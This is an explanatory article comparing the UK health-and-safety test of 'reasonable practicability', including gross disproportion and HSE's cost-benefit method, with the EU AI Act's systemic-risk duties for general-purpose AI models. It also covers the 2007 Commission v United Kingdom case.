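# Reasonable practicability and the state of the art: UK and EU safety standards for general-purpose AI

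## What are the two standards, and why compare them?

British health and safety law and the European Union's AI Act both require companies to control the risks they create, but word the limits of that duty differently. In Britain, an employer must reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). In the EU, companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models must assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. Many of them have signed a code of practice that commits them to take "appropriate" measures, often at least at the "state of the art", and to release a model only if its risks are "acceptable".

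The wording of the standards matters most for the last safety measure a company considers. Suppose an AI company has tested a new model and fitted its usual safeguards, and knows of one more measure it could take, such as delaying the release by two months for further outside testing or running a second monitoring system over every conversation. The measure would lower the risk somewhat but cost a great deal. Do the standards require the company to take it?

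The British test requires a company to take a safety measure unless it can show that the cost in money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk the measure would remove. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, tells its staff in *ALARP "at a glance"* that a company may have to take a measure even when the costs exceed the benefits.

Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the duties for the most capable models, and its text, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, contains no cost limit. A company that has signed the code may not release a model until it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If only an expensive measure would make them acceptable, the company must take it or withhold the model. It is much less clear whether the company must take the measure when the risks are already acceptable without it, because signatories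 accept that appropriate measures will "often", but not always, mean the state of the art.

### Goals and prescriptive rules

"Reasonably practicable" is a goal-based standard, which specifies the result and leaves the company to work out how to reach it, whereas a prescriptive rule specifies the measure, such as a handrail of a certain height. HSE values the goal-based approach because a company can choose the method that suits it or invent a better one, but concedes that companies and inspectors both have to exercise judgement. In most cases they can rely on good practice, meaning the measures that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law in that kind of situation.

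The EU's scheme for AI is also goal-based, at least at the top level. Article 55 obliges the company to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" without listing the measures. The code's Safety and Security chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives the detail, and some of it is very specific. One appendix sets a minimum of 256-bit security for encrypting a model's unreleased parameters (the numbers that training produces). Even there, a company may replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective. HSE gives companies much the same latitude with good practice, provided that the substitute controls the risk at least as well. The two schemes are therefore closer in form than their vocabularies suggest, but they differ on what ends the duty.

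### Models, providers and the Code

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other developers can build into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives a working rule that a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language.

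A systemic-risk model is one at the top of this group, with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Capability is hard to measure, so the Act adds a presumption, in the European Commission's *Article 51*. A model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower mark, is presumed to have such capabilities unless its developer successfully contests this. The Commission can also designate a model by its own decision.

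The capability test moves with the most advanced models, which improve every few months, while the compute threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter wrote in July 2025 that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would face its obligations. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The figure was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

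A duty with no stated cost limit is fairly easy to defend for a dozen rich companies at the frontier, but harder to defend for a small firm whose model is two generations behind. The code reduces this problem by letting a company skip some steps, including outside evaluation, for a model that is no more capable or risky than one that has already been through the full process. The British test has less need of a threshold because every decision under it takes into account both the size of the risk and the cost of the measure.

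The AI Act places the duty on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges. A firm in San Francisco or London is a provider once it offers its model in the EU. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three weeks later the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

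The code is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of meeting Article 55. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

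Companies that sign the Code may "rely on" it to demonstrate compliance with the Act until there is a European harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. This is useful to them, but weaker than a "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators will assume a company complies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) described that presumption as the reward for signing, but Article 55 gives it only to companies that follow a harmonised standard.

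### Why the comparison arises

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of large chemical plants and other major-hazard sites in Britain already write something similar. They submit safety reports, and HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* covers how they demonstrate that risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". (COMAH stands for the Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations. ALARP is in practice the same test as SFAIRP, and describes the level of risk left once a company has taken every reasonably practicable measure.)

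Advocates of safety cases for frontier AI want developers to make this kind of argument before they deploy a powerful model, and they propose a British-style duty to go with it. Anyone who argues that a system is safe enough needs a standard for "enough", and British courts have been applying one since the 1940s. That standard also suits frontier AI because nobody can yet write good prescriptive rules for the technology.

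The EU already has binding law on the same models. A signatory of the Code sends the AI Office a report with a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, which is similar to a safety case. CSET thought companies were unlikely to build different models for different jurisdictions to escape the Act, because training is expensive. A British-style duty would therefore apply largely to models that Article 55 already covers, and a company would want to know whether one argument could satisfy both. A duty specific to frontier models would be new for Britain. The Code's chairs remarked in 2025 that the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests such models, had no regulation to enforce.

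The question of expensive measures has already come up in the EU. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after recent incidents. Anyone assessing the replies will need some idea of how much change is enough.

The Commission has tested the British wording in court once, in an infringement action. An EU directive sets a result, and each member state then writes it into national law, which is called transposition. A regulation applies directly, in the same terms in every member state. If the Commission believes that a state has transposed a directive badly, it can bring an infringement action against that state in the EU's Court of Justice.

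In *Commission v United Kingdom*, the Commission argued that "so far as is reasonably practicable" in Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 weakened the Framework Directive, the EU's 1989 directive on the safety and health of workers. Its complaint, as HSE summarised it, was that the Directive contains no such qualification. The Court dismissed the case on 14 June 2007. Agence Europe's *Court accepts “reasonably practicable” qualification in British legislation* (2007) noted that Advocate General Mengozzi, a member of the Court whose recommendation the judges were free to reject, had also favoured dismissal. His reasoning was less favourable to employers, and McDonald, in *Being reasonable*, thought that it might yet lead to a tougher test.

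The UK's departure from the EU and the AI Act's status as a regulation limit how far the case applies here. Britain could use its own phrase in its statute because a directive left the drafting to national governments, but no member state can do that with Article 55. If cost is to limit what an AI provider must do in the EU, the limit has to come from the Act itself, the Code, or general principles of EU law.

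### How much, who decides, who proves

People who argue over which standard is stricter can easily confuse how much a company must do with who decides whether it has done enough and who has to prove it.

The two standards differ in how much safety they require. The British duty stops at the point where the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth, and HSE acknowledges that some risk remains at that point and that people will sometimes be harmed. The Code requires a provider to use appropriate measures and to reach an acceptable level of risk. An inspector applying the British test therefore looks mainly at the next available measure, while an official applying the Code looks mainly at the risk that remains. Either one can accept a model that the other would reject.

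Who decides may matter more. A British company makes the first judgement, but HSE decides what counts as good practice, after discussion with employers, trade unions and others, and the courts make the final ruling. Under the Code, each provider writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and must set them in advance and justify them to the AI Office. CSET saw setting them in advance as the safeguard against a company relaxing its tolerance as a launch date approaches. The EU duty has no cost limit, but it could still turn out less demanding than the British one if providers choose lenient criteria and the AI Office does not challenge them.

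A British employer that refuses a measure has to prove gross disproportion; HSE does not have to prove that the measure was worth the money. In the EU, a provider has to justify its decision to release a model in writing, and a provider outside the Code also has to demonstrate that its alternative is adequate. These EU duties do not settle who bears the burden of proof when the Commission alleges a breach and wants to impose a fine. In the 2007 case, the Commission bore the burden and lost because it had not proved its claim.

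## How does the UK test decide whether a further measure is required?

In Britain, section 2(1) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Act also requires employers to protect members of the public whom their business may affect. It does not define "reasonably practicable", and the usual definition comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine.

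### Edwards v National Coal Board

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed to do so was liable unless they could prove that preventing the breach was not reasonably practicable, according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr. In 1949 the Court of Appeal had to decide what an owner must prove to rely on this defence.

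Lord Justice Asquith compared the test to a pair of scales, with the "quantum of risk" on one side and the sacrifice that the precautions would involve, "whether in money, time or trouble", on the other. The owner has a defence if they can show "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The owner must weigh the two before any accident. A roof fall does not by itself prove that the owner should have done more, because the test depends on how large the risk was beforehand.

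The owner is excused from taking a further measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, as HSE reminds its own inspectors. HSE's *The law*, a page for the general public, describes the test as "balancing" the risk against the measures needed to control it, but a measure can still be required when its cost outweighs the risk. Lord Justice Tucker, who sat with Asquith, added that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows.

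Asquith called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible". It is physically possible to line every road in a mine with steel, or to close the mine, and a duty to do everything possible would require such measures against even a trivial risk. Under Asquith's test, the owner need not take measures that cost far too much for the safety they add.

HSE considers a company's finances irrelevant to whether a further measure is required. It tells its inspectors to ignore a company's size, its ability to pay and the viability of the particular project, so that competitors face the same requirements. Otherwise a struggling firm could lawfully run a more dangerous plant than a rich one doing the same work.

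The legal basis for this test is weaker than HSE's confident use of it might suggest. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in a safety magazine, objects that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the 1974 Act. In 1990, the House of Lords applied a weighing test to the Act itself in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty’s Inspector of Factories*, weighing the likelihood of a risk against the means of eliminating it, including cost. But that passage does not mention gross disproportion. HSE concedes that the courts have given little guidance, and no authoritative guidance on whether the permitted disproportion should grow with the risk. The weighing test is settled law, but much of the detail below is HSE's interpretation of it, and a court could interpret it differently.

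### Good practice as the floor

HSE's guidance sets out a procedure for the weighing. Most of it dates from 2001 to 2003. HSE (2025) is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework described below.

Inspectors start with good practice, which HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) tells them to expect "as a minimum". Good practice can come from HSE guidance, a standards body, a trade federation, or an unwritten but well-established industry custom. The strongest source is an Approved Code of Practice. If a company did not follow the relevant part of such a code, a court will find it at fault unless it can show that it complied with the law in some other way.

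A company can normally follow good practice instead of weighing the risks and costs itself, because HSE should already have weighed them when it recognised the practice. HSE has to satisfy itself that the practice takes account of the risks to individuals and society, the costs and benefits, and what is technically feasible. The legal duty remains the company's. Good practice applies however brief the danger. If it calls for a guard on a machine, the guard has to be there even when someone uses the machine for only five minutes.

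Good practice is a lower standard than best practice, a term HSE usually uses for something above the legal minimum. When a few companies adopt stricter controls, inspectors should not enforce those controls against everyone else until HSE has evaluated and recognised them. A practice is not lawful just because a whole industry follows it, since HSE may judge that the whole industry is doing too little. HSE also has to keep good practice under review, because new technology can make a higher standard reasonably practicable. It makes some allowance for older plant, where fitting a modern safeguard may cost far more than designing it in from the start, but it still expects partial upgrades or substitutes where these are reasonably practicable.

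*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE's fullest account of how it makes decisions, considers a stricter rule that companies should use "state of the art" controls whatever the circumstances. HSE rejected this as a complete test because it often ignores cost. For example, furniture makers would have to keep their workshops as clean as a factory that makes medicines.

### Measures beyond good practice

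Good practice may not exist for a new technology, or may not cover everything that can go wrong at a complicated site. In high-hazard situations, where one event could harm large numbers of people, HSE expects a company to go through these steps:

1. Review the accident scenarios and the existing arrangements for preventing, controlling and mitigating them.
2. Identify the relevant good practice.
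3. Comply with it as far as it applies.
4. Ask whether any other measure would reduce the risk further.
5. Work out which of those measures are reasonably practicable, and implement them.

The last step often needs no calculation. The company should take a cheap measure that removes a good deal of risk, and it can probably stop if the next measure is very expensive and barely reduces the risk.

Under HSE's rules, a company normally compares each option with its present situation. For a plant not yet built, the baseline is an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as current good practice. If several options pass the test, the company must choose the option or combination that leaves the least risk without grossly disproportionate cost. HSE cannot accept a less protective option on the grounds that it is much cheaper. A measure that costs too much across a whole system may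 still be reasonably practicable at the system's most dangerous locations. Similarly, a measure that would not justify closing the plant may be reasonable during a shutdown already planned for maintenance.

The benefit must also be net of any risk the measure creates. If a workshop installs fans that pump fumes into the street, the added risk to passers-by counts against the benefit to the workers.

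### The tolerability regions

HSE considers the total risk as well as the next measure. It sorts the total risk into three regions according to the danger to individuals and the concern the risk causes in society. *Reducing risks, protecting people* gives rough boundaries between these regions for the risk of death.

| Region | One person's risk of death per year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must change or stop, whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
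| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The company must reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable and keep it under review |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for no further action, but the legal duty continues |

A "tolerable" risk is one that society is willing to live with for the sake of some benefit, provided that someone is controlling it properly, which is not the same as an "acceptable" risk. Under a separate HSE guideline, an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. That figure goes back to the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements had been made.

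Cost does not count in the top region of the British test, where risks are unacceptable, so a company cannot keep such a risk by showing that reducing it would be ruinous. This seldom matters in practice because the limits are generous. HSE admits that they "rarely bite", and even agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) had a death rate of 1 in 12,984 in 1999/2000, far below the limit for workers. Outright bans are also rare. One covers 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen whose physical properties make exposure very hard to control.

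The regions are HSE policy and do not appear in the 1974 Act. HSE calls the numbers guidelines for use with common sense. They have nevertheless spread beyond HSE. In *Risk informed regulatory decision making*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation makes tolerability central to its own framework.

### The formula, and a chemical plant

Most of the hard cases fall in the tolerable region, and there a company may support its decision with a cost-benefit analysis, which converts both the sacrifice and the reduction in risk into money. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the rule. A company may refuse a measure only if

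**cost ÷ safety benefit > disproportion factor**

Under the UK test, the factor is greater than 1 and rises with the risk. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis it would be 1, so a measure would fail if its cost exceeded its benefit.

HSE gives the example of a chemical plant with 25 years of life left. An explosion there would kill 20 people and injure 340, and analysts estimate its likelihood at 1 in 100,000 a year. To work out how much the company should spend to eliminate that risk, HSE takes each kind of harm and multiplies the number of people affected by a money value, the yearly likelihood and 25 years.

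| Harm | People | Value of preventing each case (2003) | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

The total is small because the explosion is unlikely. It would kill 20 people and do about £37 million worth of harm by these values, but the chance of it happening at any time in the 25 years is only about 1 in 4,000. HSE then multiplies the total by 10 because the consequences are so severe, and concludes that it might be reasonably practicable to spend up to about £93,000. A measure that only halved the likelihood would have half the benefit, so the company could refuse it if it cost about £46,000.

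HSE offers this as a rough screening method that leaves out inflation and discounting (giving future sums less weight than present ones). In a fuller analysis, HSE lets companies discount future safety benefits by no more than 1.5% a year, but requires them to discount future costs by at least 3.5%. This favours safety, because distant costs shrink faster than distant benefits. Discounting the benefit at 1.5% would reduce it from £9,283 to roughly £7,700.

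Which costs a company may count matters as much as the factor. The company may include installation, training, maintenance and the losses from a shutdown needed solely to fit the measure, but not costs that fall on other people or the price of a deluxe version when a standard one would do. It must also subtract whatever the measure saves, so that the comparison uses only the remainder, which *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, from HSE, calls the "net sacrifice". HSE also distinguishes lost production from postponed production. If oil stays in the ground while engineers work on a platform, the company can still sell the oil later, so the company may count the interest on the delayed income and some operating costs, but not the oil's full value.

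### How large is the disproportion factor?

HSE has never set a formula for the factor. A company must justify the factor it uses in light of all the circumstances, and may consider what others have used for similar hazards. The checklist refers to factors "upwards of 1", and its only guide to an upper limit is that a factor of more than 10 would be "unlikely" in the explosion example.

The closest thing to a scale is a set of rules of thumb that HSE says its specialist directorates use. Its nuclear directorate started from figures that HSE gave to the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. These allowed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The directorate for other hazardous installations used similar numbers.

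HSE's principles also require that the disproportion "must always be gross", which seems hard to reconcile with a factor of 2. Few people would call a price grossly excessive because it was slightly more than double. The choice of factor makes a large difference at the chemical plant, where the company could refuse any measure costing more than about £18,600 at a factor of 2, but only those costing more than £93,000 at a factor of 10.

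### Does the test put a price on life?

HSE says the figure of £1,336,800 for a death represents many small payments for small amounts of safety. In 2001 it used a value of about £1 million, which corresponds to an average person being willing to pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 people each paid £10, they would raise £1 million and could expect to prevent one death among them. HSE calls this the value of preventing a fatality. It does not intend the figure to measure what a particular person's life is worth, or what a court should award for a death. HSE doubles the figure for cancer, on the view that people will pay more to avoid dying that way.

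That answer explains what the number means, but people living beside the plant may still object that the company can leave them at risk because removing the risk would cost too much. HSE accepts that this can happen, but limits when it can. A company cannot use a calculation to justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering, and it cannot use one to depart from good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective. HSE also thinks that the judgement of gross disproportion should reflect that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each.

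Public opinion can override the cost-benefit calculation entirely when the government makes new rules. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, a consultation showed public support for licensing. Regulations that came into force in 1996 required commercial providers of certain adventure activities to hold a licence, although the historic risk of death was low and such licensing normally applies to things like explosives and nuclear plants.

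### What if nobody knows the probability?

The explosion example depends on the estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year. Analysts can derive such an estimate from the failure rates of valves and vessels, or from past accidents, although HSE warns that too small a sample or too short a period can mislead. For a new technology, there may be no such data.

HSE distinguishes uncertainty, where people know what could affect the outcome but cannot say precisely how likely or how bad the harm is, from ignorance, where they have missed a relevant factor altogether. To guard against ignorance, HSE consults a wide range of specialists and exposes its thinking to outsiders early. Under uncertainty, it gives more weight to the consequences as the likelihood becomes harder to estimate, and in the extreme case it assumes that the event will happen. If the consequences are uncertain, it assumes what they will be.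 For instance, it may assume that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it, and impose very strict controls.

HSE's policy is to invoke the precautionary principle when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote, but the evidence is too uncertain to assess the outcomes with confidence. Good reason can come from a similarity to a known danger or from a sound theory of how the harm could occur. HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as proof of safety, though it gives some weight to a long and thorough search that finds none.

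HSE also gives sound engineering more weight than arguments about the probability of failure when a plant is potentially catastrophic. HSE has said that it would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. Under certain conditions, water turning to steam in that reactor's core could speed up the nuclear reaction, producing more heat and still more steam. HSE's objection to this design feature does not depend on an estimate of how often those conditions would arise.

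These rules settle the direction in which HSE will err, but not how far. If the chemical company had to assume that its explosion would happen, the benefit of preventing it would rise from £9,283 to about £37 million. With a factor of 10, the ceiling would rise to about £370 million, and almost any measure would fall below it and be required. The result would then depend on whether the scenario was credible enough to plan for, and on that HSE offers only a range, from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible. *Reducing risks, protecting people* also describes how HSE itself decides what to regulate. HSE welcomes companies that want to use the same method, but does not require them to.

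### Working backwards from a decision

A company that has already decided against a measure can look for figures to support the decision. It might choose a low accident rate, a high cost and a small disproportion factor, each defensible on its own. The errors multiply, so halving the likelihood of an accident and doubling the cost of the measure makes the ratio of cost to benefit four times as large. Poor risk assessment is common enough that HSE commissioned a study of it. HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* introduces the resulting report, with 26 case studies.

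HSE's first safeguard is that a cost-benefit analysis can never be the whole argument. It also expects a sensitivity analysis, in which the company varies its assumptions to see whether the answer changes. Suppose the chemical company rejects a £200,000 measure because it costs about 21.5 times the benefit. That is more than double the factor of 10, so the refusal looks justified. But if the true likelihood could be three times the estimate, the ratio might be only about 7, and the company would have to take the measure. HSE would not find the case for refusal compelling unless the company had already used a cautious estimate of the likelihood to calculate the 21.5.

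Some rules make it harder for companies to understate risk. Companies assess risk for a hypothetical person, such as someone in good health who works exactly forty hours a week with the hazard. An employer therefore cannot make a dangerous job look safe by replacing workers before any of them has been exposed for long. Companies must also consider the system as a whole, which makes it harder to divide one large risk into parts that each look negligible.

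The same temptation arises with safeguards already in place. HSE does let a company relax them if new evidence shows the danger is smaller than people thought, or if the company had voluntarily gone beyond the standard HSE recognises. The remaining controls must still reduce the risk to as low as reasonably practicable.

Good practice is the best protection against this kind of reasoning because an inspector can compare the company's proposal with it instead of relying only on the company's own figures. If a technology is too new to have established good practice, HSE looks for practice in comparable fields that it can transfer or adapt. If there is none, the inspector has little to check the company's estimates against.

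## Why did the Commission lose its 2007 case against the UK wording?

The European Commission lost because it argued about who should be liable for an accident at work, and never explained clearly enough what an employer must do to prevent one. The Court of Justice rejected its argument on liability and held that it had not proved a breach on prevention. The judges left open whether EU law lets an employer weigh the cost of a safety measure against the risk. Advocate General Mengozzi, who had advised them, thought it does not.

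### The phrase that the Directive left out

The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007) sets out two provisions of the Framework Directive. Article 5(1) requires employers to "ensure" that workers are safe and healthy "in every aspect related to the work". Article 5(4) lets member states relieve employers of responsibility for events due to unusual and unforeseeable circumstances beyond their control, and for exceptional events whose consequences they could not have avoided even with all due care. Continental lawyers call this kind of exception force majeure, and it would cover an earthquake but not a worn-out guard rail.

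Neither paragraph mentions cost, but the 13th recital in the preamble describes workers' safety as an objective "which should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations". Recitals state a law's purposes and help courts to interpret it.

British governments had got "reasonably practicable" into earlier directives. According to ETUI-REHS, the research institute of the European trade unions, Britain fought every proposal on health and safety between 1980 and 1988 and reduced the protection that the Commission had planned. It could do this because any government could veto such a directive. Britain lost its veto when a 1986 treaty change introduced majority voting.

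When governments discussed the draft Framework Directive in 1988, Britain and Ireland asked for the phrase again. They argued that an unqualified duty would be far more rigid in their countries because their judges have to apply statutes literally, while continental judges have more latitude. The Council, where the governments meet, refused the phrase and added Article 5(4) instead. Mengozzi (2007), in *Conclusioni Avvocato generale, 18 gennaio 2007, C-127/05*, cites a joint statement by the Council and the Commission that the new paragraph was meant to help solve the legal problems of the common-law countries without permitting any lower level of protection.

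Britain then changed little in its law. Mengozzi gives two reasons: the government believed the 1974 Act already met most of the Directive's requirements, and it wanted to minimise the effect of EU social policy. "So far as is reasonably practicable" therefore stayed in section 2 of the Act.

The Commission objected on 29 September 1997 in a letter of formal notice, the first step in an infringement action. Britain replied with a set of court decisions that applied the phrase. These did not persuade the Commission, which issued a final warning in July 2003 and went to court on 21 March 2005. The court gave judgment on 14 June 2007.

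### What each side argued

The Commission argued that an employer who leaves a risk in place is responsible for the harm if an accident follows, unless the accident falls within Article 5(4), an exception it wanted the Court to interpret strictly. It did not claim that employers must remove every risk. It pointed out that the Council had included the British test in the early directives but dropped it from the later ones. It also objected that British courts took the cost of prevention into account, which in its view plainly conflicted with the 13th recital.

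Suppose a guard for a factory machine would cost thirty times the value of the injuries it would prevent. The factory decides not to fit it, and a worker loses a finger. A British employer has committed no offence if the court agrees that the cost was grossly disproportionate. On the Commission's view, the employer is responsible for the injury whatever the guard would have cost, because the accident was foreseeable.

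Britain replied that Article 5(1) identifies who owes the duty and leaves the consequences of a breach to each member state. Britain argued that a state can choose civil or criminal liability, and can decide whether the individual employer, employers as a group or society as a whole pays for accidents.

Britain argued that no employer can guarantee a workplace without risk, however absolute the wording of the duty. It said the content of the duty had to come from the detailed obligations in Articles 6 to 12 and from proportionality, the general principle of EU law that a burden should go no further than its purpose requires. Several of the more specific directives referred to what was practicable or appropriate, and the treaty article behind the Directive authorised only "minimum requirements for gradual implementation". In Agence Europe's *Commission's arguments against United Kingdom on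 health and safety at work* (2007), a British government spokesman gave the example of an employee who ignores a warning sign, breaks down a locked door, climbs onto a flat roof and falls off. The employer has probably done everything reasonable, but has not eliminated the risk.

Britain argued that its test was strict, since the employer has to prove gross disproportion and the court ignores the employer's finances. It also argued that a criminal conviction deters employers better than damages, which an insurer will pay, and that injured workers could still claim social security and sue for negligence. As a fallback, Britain argued that its phrase had the same scope as Article 5(4). This was its weakest argument, since a British employer can plead gross disproportion even when a hazard is foreseeable and within the employer's control. The Court did not need to rule on it.

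Britain also relied on figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, which showed that its accident rate was below the EU average in every year from 1994 to 2000. Laurent Vogel, a researcher for the trade unions, attacked this evidence in ETUI-REHS's *“Reasonably practicable” clause flouts the framework directive*, published in March 2007, between the Opinion and the judgment. An HSE report had estimated that, for every 100,000 workers, 1,300 accidents caused at least three days' absence, about three times the 412 that employers reported. The accident statistics also left out most of the harm from work-related disease. Under-reporting in Britain does not prove that Britain did worse than its neighbours, which may under-report too. Vogel is more convincing when he says that nobody could tell what one phrase had contributed to the results, good or bad.

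Vogel also disputed Britain's claim about employers' finances. In 2002 the Court of Appeal had said, in a group of cases on stress at work, that an employer's size and resources affect what one can reasonably expect of it. The workers in those cases were suing for damages, so the ruling does not directly contradict what Britain said about prosecutions under the 1974 Act. But he maintained that British courts apply the same criteria in both kinds of case.

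### The Court on liability

The Court dealt first with the employer's liability after an accident, because most of the Commission's case depended on it. If the Directive required no-fault liability, making employers liable for every accident outside Article 5(4) even when they had not been negligent, British law would protect employers too much.

The European Court of Justice found no such requirement. Article 5(1) obliges the employer to provide a safe working environment but does not specify any form of liability. The later articles and the specific directives set out in detail what that duty involves.

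Article 5(4) seemed to offer the Commission a better argument, that if states may excuse employers for force majeure, they must hold them liable for everything else. The Court rejected that inference and agreed with Mengozzi that the paragraph only explains how much discretion states have when they put the Directive into national law. In his Opinion, Mengozzi had found it implausible that the Council would create a regime of no-fault liability by implication, in a sentence about what states may do, especially as some member states, including Britain, were hardly familiar with such liability.

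The Commission's best historical evidence was the Council's refusal to insert the British phrase, but the Court did not think this proved anything about no-fault liability. Britain and Ireland had proposed the phrase because of how their courts read statutes, and a government could vote against it without wanting employers to be liable for accidents they could not have prevented.

The refusal is better evidence about whether the Council accepted that employers could weigh costs against benefits. Vogel cites the minutes of a June 1988 working party meeting, where the Belgian delegation called that criterion unacceptable. The Court did not consider the refusal as evidence on that question.

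Finally, the Commission had not shown why no-fault liability was the only way to achieve the Directive's aim of encouraging improvements in safety. The first complaint therefore failed.

### The Court on the extent of the duty

The Commission's second complaint concerned the British test more directly. Even if employers need not be liable for every accident, the words "reasonably practicable" might still reduce what they have to do to prevent accidents.

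The Commission had accepted that the Directive does not require a workplace with zero risk, and that an employer might assess the risks and find them so small that no preventive measures were necessary. But it told the Court that the employer would still be responsible if an accident happened. Because of these concessions, the Commission had little argument left once the Court rejected that theory of responsibility.

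In an infringement action, the Commission has to prove the breach and cannot rely on any presumption. To show that British law requires less than the Directive, it therefore had to establish how much the Directive requires. It had said that the Directive does not require zero risk, but had not said how much risk the Directive allows. The Court held that the Commission had not "sufficiently clarified its interpretation" of the duty, and so had not shown how the British phrase, as British courts applied it, fell below the standard.

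The Court added that the phrase concerned criminal liability, and that the Commission had not explained how it could affect the general duty. This is puzzling, because the phrase appears in section 2 of the 1974 Act, which defines the employer's duty, while the criminal penalties are in section 33. A limit in section 2 looks like a limit on the duty itself, and only indirectly on criminal liability.

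The Court concluded that the Commission had "not established to the requisite legal standard" that Britain had breached Article 5(1) and (4). It dismissed the action and ordered the Commission to pay Britain's costs.

### Mengozzi's opinion on cost

Mengozzi also advised the Court to dismiss the case, but he examined employers' duties under the Directive in more detail, and his interpretation was much less favourable to the UK.

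Mengozzi worked the duty out from the text. An employer who must "ensure" safety has to take whatever measures prove necessary. The duty is mainly preventive, so the employer has to look for and assess risks before anyone is hurt. It also changes over time, because technical progress creates new dangers and better protection against them. The employer does not have to remove all risk, since Article 6 refers to risks that cannot be avoided and to replacing dangerous things with less dangerous ones. Mengozzi concluded that the employer must prevent or reduce every concretely foreseeable risk as far as possible, given the state of technical development.

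That definition excludes cost. In the passages that McDonald quotes in English, Mengozzi asked whether it is "technically feasible to eliminate or reduce a risk". The British test also depends on whether the measure is worth its cost, even when the employer could eliminate the risk. Mengozzi was willing to accept Britain's point that this weighing rarely favours the employer. He still considered it incompatible with Article 5(1), because the Directive seemed to him to give "priority to protecting the individual worker rather than financial enterprise".

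On this view, the factory in the earlier example must fit the guard even if it costs thirty times the benefit. If the factory fits every safeguard that technology allows and an accident still happens, it is not at fault. Mengozzi therefore wanted employers to do a great deal to prevent accidents, but he would have held them responsible for fewer accidents than the Commission would.

The Advocate General advised the Court to dismiss the case because he thought that the Commission had attacked the phrase only as a limit on liability, and that its theory of no-fault liability was wrong. That was enough to decide the case, but he added a second reason in case the Court wanted to go further. Member states may choose the form of liability, so narrow criminal liability could be lawful if civil liability was wide enough to make up for it. British workers could sue for negligence, and the Commission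 had not examined whether that was sufficient.

Vogel rejected both reasons. He insisted that the Commission had challenged the duty as well as the liability, and noted that one of the judges had understood the case that way in a report prepared for the hearing. He also doubted that civil liability could fill the gap, because British courts apply the same cost test in civil claims. *Edwards*, the source of gross disproportion, was a civil claim. The second objection seems to me stronger. However, it shows only that Mengozzi's suggestion would probably have failed on examination, and the Commission had not put the evidence before the Court.

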